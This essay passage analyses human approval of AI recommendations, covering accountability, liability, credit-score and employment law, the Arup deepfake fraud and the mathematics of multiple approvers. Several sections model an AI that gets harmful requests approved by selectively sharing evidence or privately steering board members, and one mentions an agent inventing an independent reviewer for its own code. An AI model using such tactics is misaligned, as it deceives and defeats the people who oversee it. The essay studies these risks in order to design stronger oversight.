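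What people have to answer for, and to whom, probably matters as much as whether they have to answer at all. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. Accountability might therefore make an engineer agree more with a new AI that their managers are proud of.

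The law can give her a similar reason. If the transformer burns out after she follows the AI, she can point to its analysis, but if it burns out after she overrules the AI, she has to defend her own judgement against a recommendation that turned out to be right. Unless investigators treat the two errors alike, signing may be safer for her even when it isn't safer for the town.

Higher stakes alone do not seem to be enough to restrain AI influence. In Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, people with more money at risk accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI systems that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on them became worse at noticing even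 obvious errors. Liability can give these people a reason to check the AI's answers, but they may no longer notice the errors when they do.

The experiments on accountability used automation that could not reply to users' questions. An engineer who expects an investigation might question an AI adviser for an hour and still make the wrong decision, with a better-written justification for it.

### The person who takes the blame

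The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to relying on the nearest human's responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In 2019 Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator who has little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them, though designers and airlines had created the conditions in which they failed.

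At the electricity company, a manager could choose the AI, set the quota of 60 requests and then dismiss the engineer over the one request that went wrong. Blaming her would not help the next engineer, who would have the same AI and the same hour to work in. Green has a similar worry about oversight rules.

The objection is a reason not to blame people who had no control, and lawmakers can respond by making whoever designs the process liable. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, connect responsibility to understanding how the AI reaches its decisions and having an effective way to intervene. The engineer with 60 requests meets neither condition, though her employer could give her the time and training to meet both.

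Fining the engineer cannot give her the nine extra hours she needs to check all 60 requests, but fining the company might. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, each harmful approval causes €200,000 of damage, and careful checking lowers *q* from 0.83 to 0.2. The extra hours would then prevent 0.0189 harmful approvals a day, or €3,780 of damage, and would cost €450 at €50 an hour. A company that had to pay for all the damage would therefore pay for the hours. If customers bore 90 per cent of the damage, the company would save only €378 a day, which is less than the hours cost, so it would do better not to pay for them.

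She should still bear some responsibility, because an approver who faced no consequences for signing without looking might waste the extra hours. A sensible division would hold her responsible for how she used the time and information she had, and the company for how much of each it gave her. To apply this division, a court would need a record of her workload as well as her signature.

### When a score counts as the decision

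European judges have already asked who really decides, not just who formally has the final say. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. SCHUFA added that its customers made the actual decisions.

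The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, implied that this right did not apply to its scoring because the lender had the final say. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies on it so heavily.

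The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. After the ruling, a score with this much influence is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires it, or a law with suitable safeguards permits it. When the basis is consent or a contract, people can demand human review and contest the result.

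The ruling comes close to drawing Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, and it places responsibility on the company that designed the score rather than on a bank clerk. But it does not settle how much influence is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks use the score. If banks had followed the score 70 per cent of the time, the outcome might have been different.

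A clerk who carefully checks every application would still almost always agree with a very accurate score. Whether the clerk checks hardly matters for the applicant's right to an explanation, because the score decides her case either way. But the GDPR's protection against automated decisions covers only the people those decisions are about, so it does not help a town whose engineer agreed to switch off a relay.

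### California's rule on dismissals

California has tried to regulate human review directly. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the output, and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading.

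The law is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But it shifts the burden of proof in a way that would have helped the sub-postmasters. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a decision the law covers, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice, which will be difficult without records. The dismissed person also gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system, and may ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

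The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, but it need not specify what the reviewer looked at, so in that respect it is little better than a signature. It is also unclear when an employer relies "primarily" on a system. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, commented on an earlier draft that there was no clear guidance on where relying primarily becomes relying solely. The line between relying primarily on the AI and treating it as one factor among several also matters, because an employer who claims the latter avoids the duty to corroborate.

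The penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that broke the rules 100 times would owe $50,000, probably less than a year's pay for one full-time reviewer, although courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. Workers cannot sue under the law. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says the labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce it, so the law's effect depends heavily on how many cases they take up.

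The meaning of "corroborate" may matter most. An earlier draft required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data that went into the system. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that flags an employee as chronically absent based on timecards. If the reviewer opens the personnel file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave, the employer can no longer use the output, but rechecking the timecards would only confirm the absences.

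## Whether several approvers are really independent

If three reviewers check the same misleading timecards, they will all confirm the same absences. Extra approvers therefore add protection only to the extent that they would make different mistakes.

Suppose an AI makes a harmful request to three people and has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly persuading each of them. If their errors are independent, it has a 2.7 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of persuading all three. If it needs only two of the three, it also succeeds when exactly one person resists. Any of the three could be that person, so this adds 18.9 per cent (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7). The total is 21.6 per cent, so a majority vote is only somewhat safer than a single approver.

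Now suppose that half the time all three rely on a common source, a single adviser or body of information such as the AI's own summary. They then stand or fall together, and the AI persuades all of them with a probability of 0.3. The rest of the time they judge independently, and the figure is 2.7 per cent as before. The average is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635,

or about 16 per cent, six times the figure for independent approvers. Adding more people hardly helps, because even with ten approvers the common source alone lets through 15 per cent of harmful requests. If the original three relied on it a tenth of the time instead of half, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent.

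### Agreeing to act and agreeing to stop

The effect of requiring everyone to agree depends on whether they must agree to approve an action or to stop it. If all three people must approve before the AI switches off a relay, any one of them can block it, but if the AI may go ahead unless all three agree to stop it, any one of them can let it through. Aghion and Tirole list requiring superiors to be unanimous among the things that make it harder for them to intervene.

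If the same three people each see through a harmful request 70 per cent of the time, all three see through it only 34.3 per cent of the time. The other 65.7 per cent of harmful requests go ahead.

| Rule | Harmful requests that go ahead, independent errors | The same, with a common source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 30% | 30% |
| All three must agree to act | 2.7% | 16.4% |
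| Two of three must agree to act | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| All three must agree to stop | 65.7% | 47.9% |

Under the last rule, a common source helps, since people who are right together can agree to intervene. Even so, one person deciding alone would be safer. An organisation could adopt the last rule without noticing, for example by requiring a unanimous board vote to suspend an AI that is already running.

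Requiring everyone's consent also blocks some harmless requests. If three people each independently approve 95 per cent of harmless requests, all three will approve about 86 per cent of them, while a majority will approve more than 99 per cent. Requiring unanimity may therefore block too many routine purchases.

### Leaving the checking to the others

These figures assume that people check as carefully in a group as they would alone. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good decision equally and can make it as soon as one of them knows which option is best. Each has less reason to check than she would alone, because her share is smaller and her work is wasted if somebody else finds the answer first.

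The hospital director choosing alone had a 20 per cent chance of finding the best patient-record system. If three directors split the benefit between them, checking is as hard for each of them as it was for her, and the AI behaves as before, each has only about a 6 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 17 per cent, which is lower than hers was alone.

This result depends on how much effort checking takes and how much each superior stands to gain. Aghion and Tirole point out that more superiors can improve the checking if the effort required of each one rises very steeply, as it might if everyone has one spare hour and nobody can find a second. If each of the three directors stood to gain as much as the original one, each would have about a 15 per cent chance, and together about 38 per cent. A company that wants two signers to check carefully should therefore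 hold each responsible for the whole decision instead of letting them share the blame.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors with conflicting interests may also be keener to investigate proposals themselves and less willing to rely on each other's recommendations. But one of them is more likely to veto a proposal, and where decisions are more collegial, a subordinate may be able to play them off against one another.

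### Winning one person to win the rest

*Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies someone who needs a whole group's approval and controls who sees the evidence. The evidence is true, but it takes effort to study. Members who haven't seen it can still learn something when a colleague studies it and approves.

Suppose the hospital's AI wants a new rota system, and both the finance director and the head nurse have to approve it. Each of them will either gain 100 or lose 100 from the system, and studying the report costs 10. In the model, a person who could gain *G* or lose *L* signs without looking if she thinks the chance of a gain is at least

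*L*/(*G* + *L*),

which is 50 per cent here. The finance director puts his chance at 40 per cent and the nurse puts hers at 30 per cent, so neither will sign blind.

The AI gives the report only to the finance director. He studies 100 such proposals and approves the 40 that benefit him. Suppose their interests overlap enough that 21 of those 40 also benefit the nurse. Once she knows he has approved, her chance of a gain rises from 30 to 52.5 per cent, and she signs without seeing the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. All 40 proposals go through, and 19 of them harm her.

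After his approval, reading the report would be worth 42.5 to her on average, compared with 5 for signing without reading it. But if she could read it, she would stop the 19 proposals that harm her, so the AI does better by not giving it to her. The AI has told no lies, and both signatures are sensible given what each person knows.

The cascade fails if the finance director's and the nurse's interests are unrelated. The nurse then learns nothing from the finance director's approval, and the AI has to give both of them the report. On average, only the 12 proposals in 100 that benefit both of them go through. The cascade also fails if everyone knows that the finance director is so enthusiastic that he would never bother to read the report. His support is then useless to the AI, though colleagues who mistake his enthusiasm for research might still follow him.

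Adding an approver can make approval more likely. Suppose half of all possible approvers are moderates, who study the report and approve 40 per cent of proposals, and half are sceptics, who would refuse everything if they decided alone. A single approver chosen at random approves 20 per cent of proposals on average. Two chosen at random include at least one moderate 75 per cent of the time. If a sceptic paired with a moderate follows the moderate's decision, pairs approve 30 per cent of proposals on average.

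Unlike Caillaud and Tirole, Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, find that a larger group always makes unanimous approval harder to win. They attribute the difference to the effort of studying the evidence, which is zero in their model. Caillaud and Tirole's model probably fits overloaded approvers better, since they have a strong reason to let a colleague do the reading.

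Bardhi and Guo also show that when everyone is deciding the same question and all must agree, the adviser does exactly as well as if he faced only the most demanding person. Suppose two of Kamenica and Gentzkow's judges, who convict at 50 per cent certainty, sat with a third who required 90 per cent. The first two would add no protection, but the third would save nearly all the innocent defendants whom the other two would have convicted without her.

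That protection can disappear if the adviser doesn't need everyone's approval. Suppose one approval out of two is enough, and the AI advises each person privately. Each knows that her vote matters only when the other person refuses. The AI nearly always tells both to approve, even when the project is bad for both. It rarely tells just one of them to approve, but does so 100 times as often when the project is good for both as in any other situation. A person who considers only the case where her vote matters therefore concludes that the project is probably good, and she follows the advice. Yet a project that is bad for both goes through 99 per cent of the time.

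This adviser has to know what is good for each person and commit to a pattern of advice that both people understand. Few real approvers would reason this way, and Bardhi and Guo note that the result could change if the approvers shared what they had been told. They still see the result as an argument for requiring unanimity when someone privately gives each member of a group evidence about everybody's interests. An AI assistant that talks separately to each member of a board could be in that position.

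### Colleagues who were not there

Banks and public agencies often require two people to approve a transaction, a rule called the four-eyes principle. Laboratory evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In a 2011 experiment, the economist Jan Schikora found more corruption in a bribery game when two people decided together than when one decided alone. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others. This suggests that a second approver may not protect against bribes, which an AI might offer or arrange, but it doesn't show how well two honest people detect deception.

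A fraud against the British engineering company Arup shows how criminals can fake the agreement of colleagues. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video conference and, according to a police account that Dezeen cites, felt reassured because the other people "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized".

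They were all deepfakes, imitations of real people that the fraudsters had made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Fortune (2024) reported that he discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with the head office in Britain.

In earlier scams of this kind, the victim spoke to one fake person. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* quotes a police superintendent as saying that this time the criminals faked a whole meeting. The extra faces made the request more convincing but added no evidence, because the same fraudsters controlled them all. An AI agent in the AI Security Institute's exercise tried something similar when it invented an independent reviewer for its own code.

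The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, says that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance using public videos of the officer, so there was no real interaction with the employee. They ended it on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. An unexpected question might have exposed them. The police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test them on the content of the conversation, and to confirm payment requests by phone. A live imitation could pass the first test and perhaps the second, so the safest of the three is a call to a number from the company's own directory.

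It is unclear whether Arup required a second approver for these transfers, so the case does not show that the four-eyes principle failed. It does suggest that a second approver should not rely on the same evidence as the first. In the same video conference, she would have seen the same fake colleagues and might well have signed. Phoning the head office before the first transfer, without joining the conference, would probably have stopped the fraud.

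### Second opinions from other AIs

An approver who doubts one AI can ask several, but she may give their agreement too much weight. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read the AIs' advice and then gave a final one.

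Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and people were right about 64 per cent of the time before they saw any advice. People predicted incomes correctly 73.7 per cent of the time with advice from three AIs and 70.6 per cent of the time with advice from one. Three AIs also helped with the dating predictions but made no clear difference to the reoffending predictions. Five were not clearly better than one on any task.

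How people responded to three AIs depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed:

| Prediction | The three AIs | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the majority's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income | Split | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | Split | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |
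| Dating | Split | 65% | 37% |

People who had started with the right answer about someone's income gave it up 79 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 40 per cent of the time when one AI disagreed with the other two. A dissenter also made people less willing to accept good advice. The right number of dissenters therefore depends on whether the approver mainly has to prevent a disaster or avoid blocking useful work.

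Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were usually more accurate when they agreed. Some participants also said they felt pressure to go along with the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could exploit this by running many agents to create an "artificial majority", which would be far easier than recruiting human advisers.

The advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with explanations written by a language model. They could not argue back, and the study doesn't show how often leading AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, tested this on more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In those cases, an approver who treated agreement as confirmation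 would have accepted a wrong answer.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. Today's models are newer than those in that study, so the 60 per cent figure may no longer hold. But if the pattern has continued, a second leading model will be least useful for catching the mistakes that the best models share.

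### What makes approvers independent

Separate information matters most, because careful people who read the same false summary can all reach the same wrong conclusion. At the electricity company, the engineer could read the relay's log and the manager could phone the crew that tested it on Friday, so that each would have a fact the AI did not supply. Separate tools help for the same reason. A meter that the AI cannot alter is a better safeguard than a second AI from another company, which is only a modest improvement.

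Giving approvers different incentives makes it harder for the AI to use one approver's consent to win another's. The company could make the manager responsible for the safety of the transformer and someone else responsible for the cost of power cuts. The manager could then infer less from the engineer's approval about whether to give his own, and he would have more reason to check for himself. The company would have to accept that approvers would refuse some good requests, particularly if each cares only about their own part of the problem.

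Approvers should also write down their judgement before they discuss the request. This can stop the first approver's opinion from influencing the second, although in Jones and Sabour's experiments, recording a first answer did not reliably protect people against an AI's arguments. Secret votes alone would not be enough. The head nurse knows that her signature matters only if the finance director also signs, so she can assume that he will and sign in reliance on research she thinks he has done. The hospital should give her the report too and ask her what she found in it.

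A company can test how independent its approvers are by sending each of them the same harmful test requests separately. Suppose two people each approve 30 out of 100. If their errors are independent, they should both approve about nine of the same requests. If they rely on a common source half the time, the overlap should be about 20. A large overlap does not prove that they share a source, because some requests are harder to recognize as harmful. But if they approve exactly the same 30, the second approver adds no protection, whatever the reason for the overlap.
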